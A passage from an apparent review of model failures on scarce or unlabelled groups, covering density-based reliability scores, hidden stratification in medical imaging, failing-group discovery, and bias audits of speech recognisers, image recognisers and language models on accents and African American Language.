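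The bound is too loose to predict an error rate. It also applies to the error averaged over neighbouring regions, which can differ from the error in the region itself. Ji and colleagues therefore used it only to rank inputs from most to least reliable. To keep the calculation manageable, they took the on-off pattern from a single late layer, and they chose the weights and *δ* using labelled validation images.

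### Discarding unreliable inputs

The researchers tested the ranking on two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 networks classified 70–73% of all test images correctly, and 90–92% of those that remained after they discarded the images with the highest bounds. For CIFAR-10, discarding such images raised accuracy from 91–92% to 98–99%.

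These gains are averages over many thresholds, including strict ones that discard most of the images. A system that answers nearly every input can't gain as much. If a model is right 70% of the time and discards 10% of its inputs, even a perfect ranking can raise its accuracy only to 78% (70/90).

Plain confidence did almost as well. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it is low when the model is confident. The table compares the two scores by their AUC (area under the curve). For detecting a model's own mistakes, AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as less reliable than a randomly chosen right one. For detecting unfamiliar images, here photographs of house numbers, it is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less reliable than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC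 of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Density bound | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the model's own mistakes | 0.89–0.91 | 0.89–0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, the model's own mistakes | 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 model shown house numbers | 0.89–0.92 | 0.86–0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 model shown house numbers | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |

Ji and colleagues note that entropy is simpler and takes less computation but requires a model that outputs probabilities. Some distance measures did much worse than either. A score based on distance to the nearest class had an AUC of only 0.47 to 0.74 for detecting the models' own mistakes. The experiments link density to error, but they didn't divide the images into groups, so they don't show that the low-density images came from scarce groups.

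*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that, in medical imaging, methods based on representations were better than confidence at recognising unfamiliar inputs but worse at catching mistakes. Using these methods to reject inputs could lower a system's accuracy.

### Robots and roads

Distance from the training data can matter much more when examples are few than when they are plentiful. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a low-cost robot arm learned from human demonstrations and was tested on ten placements of a ball. With 12 demonstrations, the median placement was 25 mm from the nearest training position, and the correlation between distance and success was −0.53. With 200 demonstrations, every placement was within 11 mm of a training position, and the correlation was +0.15. These distances are physical, not measured in representation space. The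 researchers call the link suggestive because ten placements are too few to separate the effect of distance from that of other features of a layout.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, studied larger robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested alarms meant to go off before the robot fails. One used the Mahalanobis distance to check whether a step's representation was closer to those of failed training steps or successful ones. Another was a small network trained on the steps leading up to failures. The table shows how well each detected failures in time, on a scale where 100 is perfect and alarms set off at random at the start of an attempt would score 20.

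| Test | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, new tasks | Trained alarm, familiar tasks | Trained alarm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three of ten tasks withheld | 85.7 | 40.2 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Simulation, a whole skill withheld | 71.2 | 15.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot, one of eight tasks withheld | 43.0 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

In both simulations, distance was the better alarm on familiar tasks but the worse one on new tasks. When the researchers withheld a whole skill, such as pushing a button, distance did no better than chance. An alarm based on similarity to past failures depends on having past failures that resemble the next one.

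O'Brien and colleagues used regions of representation space to predict how accurate a model would be in a new place. They fitted a decision tree, a sequence of up to ten yes-or-no questions about the numbers in a representation, to divide labelled test images into regions with different error rates. They then counted how many unlabelled images from elsewhere fell into each region:

predicted error = Σ (share of new images in region × error rate in region).

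This is the same weighted average that gave the pedestrian detector its 7.6% error in the foggier region, but taken over parts of representation space instead of named groups. One test moved a pedestrian classifier from American driving scenes to German city streets. Across pedestrians, skin lesions and animals, the method gave the best predictions in 13 of 15 tests. It assumes that the error rate within each part stays the same, and it counts images outside the tested range as unknown.

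### Why distance is not enough

Low density does not always lead to errors. Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, trained networks on 9,000 artificial datasets, each generated from two overlapping clusters of numbers so that the correct probability of each label was known at every point. Large errors occurred mostly where data was sparse and nearly all from one cluster. But in one dataset the error stayed small everywhere, even far from the centre, where both conditions held. Extrapolation works if the learned pattern continues into the sparse area. A system that refused every distant input would therefore refuse some that it would have answered correctly, and probably more of them for scarce groups.

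The more dangerous mistakes occur in regions dense with training examples. Suppose the detector represents a person crouching in fog in almost the same way as hundreds of litter bins from its training data. The image then has many close neighbours, all labelled "no pedestrian", so the detector is wrong with high confidence, and neither distance nor confidence would reveal the error.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes an extreme version called feature collapse, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same point. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that both kinds of input are then the same distance from any given class centre, so they have the same density. No measure computed from the representation can separate them.

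Developers can reduce the problem by constraining the network so that inputs that differ also have different representations:

*a* × |*x* − *x*′| ≤ |*z* − *z*′| ≤ *b* × |*x* − *x*′|,

where *z* and *z*′ are the representations of inputs *x* and *x*′, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. In a test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, a constraint of this kind removed the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which density alone was still not enough to show whether a prediction was correct.

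Choosing a distance measure is also difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the best one depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which developers don't have in advance. In the two-number example, an image at (11, 2) is twice as far from the centre as Q but has a smaller Mahalanobis distance (2 rather than 3). Dividing by the spread makes unfamiliar images easier to detect if they differ from the training images in the second number, but harder if they differ in the first.

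Ji and colleagues found confident mistakes of this kind when they showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The networks' representations of other mammals and vehicles tended to fall in denser regions than those of less similar objects. The CIFAR-100 images that the bound wrongly classed as reliable tended to resemble CIFAR-10 classes.

Training a network to minimize average loss also shapes the representation in which researchers measure distance. A feature that helps with only 5% of the images barely lowers the average loss, so the network may never learn it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore variables irrelevant to the label, and that subtle changes in how a hospital takes an image can lower accuracy without triggering an alarm based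 on distance. Distance from the training data therefore depends partly on the other two causes, data selection and the training objective.

### Failing groups that nobody labelled

Representations can also help developers find groups they never thought to define. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

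Their main example is the collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in the NIH chest X-rays from the section on data mixtures. A radiologist reviewed a model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model flagged an image, it was correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

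About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and a hospital using the model to find new cases would presumably need it mainly for patients without drains.

*Slicing Through Bias* later tested whether drains also explained the difference in accuracy between men and women. In CheXpert, the difference was statistically significant when the proportion of patients with drains varied naturally between the sexes, but not after the researchers balanced the data by drains.

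Scarcity did not explain every hidden failure that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98% of fractures overall, but 91% of a type that made up 13% of fractures and 90% of subtle fractures, which made up 6%. But in a set of limb X-rays, images with metal implants were among the easiest to classify, although they made up only 11% of the abnormal images. The hardest were images of degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The original labels had marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

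To find such groups without a radiologist, the researchers used k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They clustered the network's representations of test images with the same label, then compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method did not work on the limb X-rays, where implants appeared in 29% and 26% of the images in the two clusters. It can find a group only if the network's representation separates that group from the rest.

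*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, which read both images and text, can still fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy. It tests every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels so that differences in patients' conditions aren't mistaken for demographic gaps.

### Automatic discovery of failing groups

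According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods for finding failing groups searched recorded categories, such as a patient's age, and could miss anything nobody had recorded. Later ones search representations. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Represent each labelled image with CLIP or a similar model of pictures and text.
2. Group images that are close together and also share similar labels and predictions, so that mistakes of one kind tend to end up in the same cluster.
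3. Find the phrase whose representation best matches the cluster, such as "a photo taken at night".

Using CLIP avoids relying on the failing model's own representation, which may have lost the relevant feature during training. But CLIP is less accurate on concepts that were rare in its own training data, so it may be unreliable for the rarest groups.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a group on which the model was known to do badly. The groups were rare subclasses, cases where a shortcut failed, or subsets with many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the group exactly in 35% of cases.

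A discovered cluster can also be too broad to act on. *CB-SLICE* (2026) aims for narrower clusters, each with one cause of failure. Its example is splitting blond men in the celebrity photographs into young men and men with rosy cheeks.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Developers can also estimate how badly a model does on its worst group without identifying the group. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction *α* of the data and that developers can describe with chosen attributes *Z*, such as age and income. They first train a second model to predict the loss from *Z*. If *μ*(*Z*) is the predicted loss, the worst case is

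*W*(*α*) = mean of *μ*(*Z*) over the fraction *α* of the data where *μ*(*Z*) is highest.

This is CVaR from the previous section, applied to expected losses rather than to the losses of individual examples, which makes the estimate much less pessimistic. For detector A, CVaR at *α* = 5% was 68%. If *Z* is visibility, *W*(5%) is 30%, the actual error rate in low visibility. *W*(10%) is 16%, because half of the worst 10% of images are clear.

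The developers can also choose an acceptable error rate and solve for the smallest *α* that meets it. For an error rate of 10%, that *α* is 17.5%, so every subpopulation defined by visibility that makes up at least 17.5% of the data has an error rate of 10% or less.

Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The loss for the worst 5% was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well on the worst subpopulations as more complex models.

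Four satellite-image classifiers were 59% to 61% accurate on images from the same years as their training data. Estimates from those years favoured a model based on CLIP. On later images from Africa, that model was 38% accurate and the others were 31% to 33% accurate. The method therefore picked the best of the four, but even that model did not work well there.

The quality of this estimate depends on the attributes recorded in the dataset. A dataset with patients' ages but no record of chest drains wouldn't reveal the failure that the radiologist found.

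### Predicting accuracy without labels

All of these methods for finding or measuring failing groups need labelled test examples. Performance predictors estimate a model's accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset. One learns a confidence threshold from labelled data, then predicts accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds that threshold.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such predictors on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they compared the models' predicted and true rankings, using a correlation that is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they are reversed. Nine of the ten predictors scored above 0.7 on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions. Only four did on a similarly corrupted version of ImageNet, and only two did on a smaller version of that dataset.

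The results were much worse on three datasets with strong shortcuts, where the researchers tested models only on the group that the shortcut harms: waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, and women with an illness in CheXpert. One predictor scored above 0.7 on Waterbirds and a different one did on CheXpert, but none did on CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were too confident. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, and a predictor based on confidence then counts the mistake as a correct answer.

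The test itself may cause part of the failure. One predictor compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in earlier data. Every image in the Waterbirds test shows a waterbird, so a model that labels them all correctly predicts an unusual mix and looks unreliable. This probably explains why that predictor's ranking was almost exactly reversed, at −0.96.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues used single categories from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to test five predictors that don't need a variety of labels. These categories are also subpopulations, but they have no strong shortcut. The table shows the average correlation for the same five predictors.

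| Test | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Single categories in PACS | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.29 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.28 |
| Women with an illness in CheXpert | −0.50 |

The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that these predictors are less reliable when a model uses shortcuts than when it is tested on a subpopulation. A pedestrian detector that relies on painted crossings could therefore appear accurate on unlabelled images of people crossing elsewhere. Its developers would have to label some of the images to find out how many of those people it misses.

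## Tests of released speech, image and language systems

People outside a company can seldom retrain its models or look inside them, but they can send a released system inputs from different groups and count the mistakes. These tests measure failures in products that people use, though they are weaker evidence about causes, because companies rarely publish their training data and the groups' recordings or photographs usually differ in several ways.

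### Faces and voices

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They sorted the faces by both gender and skin type, and the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The two existing benchmarks they analysed were poorly suited to revealing this gap because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, so an average score would mostly reflect accuracy on those faces.

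In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues did a similar test of speech recognition. Researchers in this field measure mistakes by the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of words spoken, *S* is how many of them the system replaced with other words, *D* is how many it left out, and *I* is how many words it added. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the system writes "turn the light of", two of the four words are wrong and the WER is 50%.

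Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the average word error rate was 19% for white speakers, 35% for Black speakers and over 40% for Black men.

The gap could have come from the speakers' words or from how they pronounced them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the original finding that the gap was equally large on identical phrases, so differences in wording can't be the main explanation. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) adds that the systems' vocabularies covered a larger proportion of the Black speakers' words. That leaves the acoustic model, the component that interprets the sounds. Koenecke and colleagues blamed a shortage of Black speakers in its training data, according to Kuhn and Kersken's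 *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024).

Outsiders couldn't check this, because they didn't have the companies' data. The recordings also came from two collections. The white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in places such as Washington, DC, and Rochester, so region and recording conditions may have contributed to the gap.

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) comes closer to testing whether scarce training data causes the errors. The researchers used a classifier to find speech in African American Language (AAL) and fine-tuned a recogniser on it. The recogniser's word error rate for AAL fell by a relative 7.7%, and the relative gap between AAL and mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. These results are consistent with scarcity being part of the problem, but most of the gap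 remained.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested systems from four of the same companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The table shows the systems' word error rates. The Yakama are a Native American people in Washington State.

| System | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
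| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers is 5 points here, compared with 16 in 2020, but the two tests used different speakers and recordings, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Comparing companies is more informative. Amazon's system did better on every group than any other system did on white speakers. IBM's did equally well on Black and white speakers but much worse on Mexican Americans, which a test of only the first two groups would have missed.

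### Household objects around the world

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial image recognisers and one trained on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, the household photograph collection discussed in earlier sections, which then covered 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the object.

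"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" (2019) tested six publicly available image-recognition systems on photos of household items from around the world. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems labeled a photo of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

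DeVries and colleagues suggest that objects of the same kind look different from place to place or appear in unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They also found geographic gaps in three popular image collections, like those in the section on data audits, and showed that searching for the same thing in Hindi and English can return quite different pictures.

Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but the gap has not closed. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, another collection of household objects from around the world. For each point of accuracy gained on the standard ImageNet test, models gained about 1.4 points on three common robustness tests but only 0.5 on Dollar Street.

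Accuracy on Dollar Street rose for both Europe and Africa, but almost twice as fast for Europe. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Some of that increase occurs because a model that recognises hardly anything can't have a large gap. But even the ResNets, an older family of models, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. The corresponding gaps on GeoDE were smaller, at 5.0 and 6.5 points.

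Richards and colleagues then retrained the last layer of one model on Dollar Street photographs. Its average accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23% to 77%, and the accuracy gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Such a large gain suggests that the model mainly learned Dollar Street's names for things. However, the gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 points to 1.6, although the model had not trained on GeoDE photographs.

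Some of the apparent failures come from Dollar Street's labels. The label "refrigerator" can refer to a clay pot that keeps food cool, so a system that correctly answers "pot" may be marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used language models to identify the object in each photograph and found that, on average, 38% of the photographs in a category did not match its label. When they replaced labels such as "bed" with descriptions of what the object is for, such as sleeping, CLIP's performance gap between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

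Standard benchmarks also leave out many rare objects. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 rarest objects in their collection, such as the calabash, a container made from a gourd. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include eight of these objects, and GeoDE's 40 include none.

*No Filter* (2024) provides causal evidence by comparing models trained on different data. Training only on images with English captions widened the accuracy gap between income levels on Dollar Street. Training on images with captions in all languages raised accuracy on four tests of cultural diversity but lowered it on ImageNet.

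More recent studies still find gaps between income groups and between regions. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models will perform on unfamiliar data, reports that better models are more accurate for every income group but gain more percentage points on higher-income homes. *GIMMICK* (2025) tests the cultural knowledge of models that take both images and text. GPT-4o scored 15 to 19 points lower on items from sub-Saharan Africa than on Western ones, depending on the measure. Recognising a festival or a dish takes factual knowledge as well as vision, so these scores are not directly comparable with those for household objects.

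### Sixteen speech recognisers, 2021 to 2025

Most of these studies tested systems at a single point in time. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognisers on the same recordings to find out whether accent gaps had narrowed over time. The recognisers ranged in date from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025), and included several versions of OpenAI's Whisper and systems from Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Carnegie Mellon University.

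The researchers considered 39 collections of accented English and rejected those that lacked accent labels, had no native speakers for comparison or contained too many unintelligible recordings. They kept four, which they divided into eight datasets. None of the developers had used these datasets to evaluate their systems. In seven of the eight, the reference accent was mainstream American English, and in the other it was the standard accent of southern England. For each dataset, the researchers calculated

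gap = WER on the hardest accent − WER on the reference accent,

where the hardest accent is the one with the highest average WER across the 16 systems.

The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern English speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese compared with American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It declined significantly over time in only two datasets, one of accents from Britain and Ireland (correlation with release date −0.75) and one of sentences read mostly by people who had learned English as a second language (−0.60). In the second dataset, the system that did best on Vietnamese, the hardest accent, still had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish recordings, the gap widened again with each of the last three releases, and the newest system's gap was as large as the average for the whole period.

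The study could have missed a moderate decline in the other six gaps, because with only 16 systems a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant. It does show that any improvement was neither large nor steady.

### Accuracy lost between generations

Some newer systems did much worse than older ones. Meta's MMS, released in May 2023, can transcribe more than 1,000 languages. On one list of short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its word error rate was 65 percentage points higher than that of the Whisper version released five months earlier, and on another list it was 45 points higher. NVIDIA's Canary, from 2025, is the top multilingual system on a public leaderboard, with an error rate of about 5%. When a Nkore speaker read "draw me a sheep", Canary wrote "turn me a say", while the Whisper version from 2022 transcribed the sentence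 correctly.

To compare such losses, Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in WER over every pair of systems in which the later one did worse on an accent. The table shows these averages in percentage points.

| Recordings | Reference accent | Hardest accent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers, read sentences | 3.9 | 11.4 (Vietnamese) |
| Second-language speakers, describing pictures | 7.5 | 9.8 (Korean) |
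| Speech Accent Archive, one set passage | 11.6 | 11.7 (Korean) |
| Britain and Ireland | 8.4 | 16.5 (Irish) |
| *The Little Prince* | 2.5 | 3.6 (Vietnamese) |
| Declaration of Human Rights | 1.2 | 3.8 (Cantonese) |
| Short sentences, first list | 2.3 | 11.8 (Nkore) |
| Short sentences, second list | 2.7 | 14.1 (Nkore) |

The average loss was larger for the hardest accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two, the Speech Accent Archive and the recordings from Britain and Ireland.

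These averages probably exaggerate the contrast. By choosing the accent with the highest average WER, the researchers favoured accents on which at least one system had failed badly. A WER of 30% also has more room to vary than one of 3%. Whisper and MMS were also made by different companies for different purposes, so someone who only updated Whisper would not have experienced the 65-point loss, though someone who switched to the newer MMS because it covered more languages could have.

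The researchers could compare systems on the same recordings more reliably than they could attribute the whole gap to accent. One of the four collections has only four speakers for each accent, and in the picture-description dataset, one of the researchers recorded the only American sample. Most of the accents belong to people who learned English later in life, who may also hesitate more or read less fluently.

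### What average scores leave out

Developers could have noticed these losses only by testing for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations of English in the systems' technical reports, treating each test of one system family on one dataset as an evaluation. Only 12 used a dataset designed to include a range of accents. Four of the ten system families, including MMS and Omnilingual, had no such evaluation.

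Reporting only the average over a dataset can hide a failure on accented speech, even if the dataset includes many accents. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which 29 hours are accented English. If a new system's word error rate (WER) on those 29 hours doubled from 20% to 40%, its average WER over the whole collection would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, which a small improvement on the other recordings would offset.

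Testing in more languages doesn't necessarily help either. FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark, uses recordings of native speakers of each language, and Metzger and colleagues report that the English ones sound mainstream American. A system can therefore do well in a hundred languages without anyone testing it on Nigerian or Vietnamese English.

Metzger and colleagues compare benchmarks to regression tests, which programmers rerun after each change to check that everything still works. The developers of MMS, for example, acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard benchmarks, and accepted this because they aimed to cover more languages. But they could judge this trade-off only for the kinds of speech in their tests.

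### English dialects in language models

Written questions avoid differences in microphones and voices, and researchers can write the same question in two dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used such pairs to look for the point at which language models begin to treat dialects differently. The main dataset contained 1,200 questions on mathematics, logic, planning and algorithms, each in standard American English and AAL. The table shows the models' accuracy when they could reason step by step before answering. The last column is calculated from the other two.

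| Model | Standard English | AAL | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 12% |

Every model did worse on the AAL questions, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, scores dropped by between 1.5 and 5.7 points. Because the strongest models make few mistakes, a drop of three or four points increases their errors by a third or more.

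One possible explanation is that the rewriting changed the questions' meaning. Yang used a separate model to compare representations of the standard and AAL versions of texts in two other collections. Their average cosine similarity was 0.92 for tweets that people had rewritten and above 0.98 for texts that a program had converted. Unrelated texts scored 0.41. These results make a large change of meaning unlikely, though a few pairs could still be faulty despite the high average.

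### Changing how the model splits words

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Common spellings are often kept as whole words, while rarer ones are broken into fragments. For example, "building" may be one token, while "buildin'" becomes three. AAL texts averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions, and the same pattern appeared with all seven tokenisers that Yang tested.

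To test whether this fragmentation caused the lower accuracy, Yang split every question into single characters for nine models, so that both dialects were divided in the same way. The gap should have shrunk if ordinary tokenisation were the main cause, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change.

The models' internal representations still differed between the dialects. A simple classifier, given a model's representation just before its answer, correctly identified whether the question was in AAL or standard English at least 99% of the time when the input was split into ordinary tokens and at least 86% of the time when it was split into single characters.

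This is an experiment because Yang changed one part of the process and kept the model the same. It shows that how a trained model splits a question into tokens is not the main reason for the gap. It can't rule out harm from tokenisation during training, because all nine models were trained on text split in the ordinary way.

### Gradients, rewards and representations

Yang then examined how AAL would affect a model during training. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how each parameter would have to change for the model to predict that text better. If a model learned from a question's content regardless of dialect, the two versions of the question should have similar gradients.

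The gradients for a standard English question and its AAL rewrite had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English question had about the same effect as rewriting it in AAL, with a similarity of 0.36. The models' loss per token was also about 0.56 higher on AAL, so they typically gave each correct token a little over half the probability that they gave correct tokens in standard English.

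Yang concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from. The measurements fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Yang measured finished models and did no training, and unrelated questions in standard English may have similar gradients partly because they share a formal style. The similarity between the gradients for a question's two versions was also almost unrelated to whether the model answered both correctly (correlation −0.01), so there is little evidence that the difference in gradients causes the mistakes.

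After the first stage of training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to both versions of each question. Eight scored the two versions significantly differently, but not in a consistent direction. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English for algorithms and to AAL for logic and planning, and all these differences were small. When the models scored single tokens without context, they generally gave higher scores to those found only in the dialect texts. Reward models could affect how a language model treats AAL, but these results don't indicate a general penalty against it.

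Finally, Yang compared the effects of AAL with those of random typing errors and translation into other languages. In a model's last layer, the AAL version of a question stayed closer to the standard version than almost any other altered version did. But it reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while none of the others reduced it by more than 1.2. As in the previous section, a small distance between representations did not guarantee a correct answer.

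Yang describes the dialect gap as accumulating at every stage, but the evidence for this is uneven. Because the questions were matched, the results show that wording caused the lower accuracy, and the character test largely rules out one explanation. The results for gradients, rewards and representations are correlations. They show that models process the two dialects differently at several stages, but not how much each stage contributes to the wrong answers. Yang acknowledges that only controlled training could show where the gap arises.

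### Grammar rules and extra dialect training

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program to convert standard multiple-choice questions into six other varieties of English. They tested three older models, including GPT-4o-mini. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.9 points for African American English and 3.1 for Singaporean English.

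The researchers also report losses of up to 20%, but that figure includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so rewording them could not raise the score. For example, Gemma-2B lost 21.6% of its correct answers on one test when the questions were converted into Singaporean English. Its accuracy over all questions stayed at 34.1% because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Many of the changes in a weak model's answers may just be different guesses.

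One part of the study changes a single grammar rule at a time. Three rules caused much of the loss in accuracy: using "it" instead of "there" in sentences such as "it's a problem here", leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". In the American dialects, one of these rules alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the lost accuracy on the questions to which it applied. Developers could therefore add training examples for a few rules, several of which occur in more than one dialect.

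The two studies provide further evidence that the number of tokens isn't the main problem. Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English in Yang's measurements, but it had the largest losses of the six varieties on most of the tests by Pan, Choi and colleagues. Both studies used the same conversion program, which applies grammar rules mechanically and may produce sentences that few people would write. The second study cites evidence that AAL written by people lowers accuracy more than AAL generated by the program, so the losses it reports may be too low.

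If scarcity is the cause, extra training on dialects should help. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued training three small models on about 20 million tokens of text and transcribed speech from 18 varieties of English, then trained them to follow instructions. On a language test rewritten in African American Language (AAL), Qwen's score rose from 56.1% to 65.6%, Llama's hardly changed (43.2% to 43.8%), and Gemma's fell from 52.8% to 43.7%. All three models did worse on the original standard English version, so the extra training had damaged some of their general abilities. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, and 20 million tokens is very little compared with the models' original training data.

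Painter and colleagues also point out that most tests measure only whether a model understands a dialect. A model may understand a question in Indian or Northern British English but reply in standard American English. Not everyone wants an answer in their own dialect, but they argue that people should have the choice.

### Whether scale closes the gaps

Many developers expect such gaps to shrink as they train larger models on more data, and some evidence supports this. Accuracy on household objects has risen in every region, and accent gaps narrowed in two of Metzger and colleagues' eight datasets. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which larger language models recalled more rare facts, but they also report that most of the improvement from scale is in common knowledge.

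Whether a gap between groups has narrowed can depend on how one measures it. Suppose a new system reduces the error rate from 10% to 2% for one group and from 20% to 8% for another. The difference has fallen from 10 percentage points to 6, but the second group's error rate has risen from twice the first group's to four times as high. A user in the second group deciding whether to rely on the system would care most about the 8% error rate, while someone comparing how well it serves different people might care more about the ratio.

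Greater scale has not reliably removed the gaps in language or image models. In Yang's test, Qwen-3 27B lost 4.4 points on AAL and the much smaller 8B version lost 1.5, but in the Llama and Gemma families the larger model lost less. Richards and colleagues found that neither larger image models nor larger training sets narrowed the regional gap. In the earlier experiment with 100 billion images, the income gap in naming household objects also barely changed.

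These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of scale. A company that releases a larger model usually changes the training data and methods too, and outsiders can seldom tell which change mattered. A larger training set may contain ten times as many recordings of American newsreaders but no more of Nkore speakers. If recognition of Nkore speech then failed to improve, that would reveal little about how much adding Nkore recordings could help.

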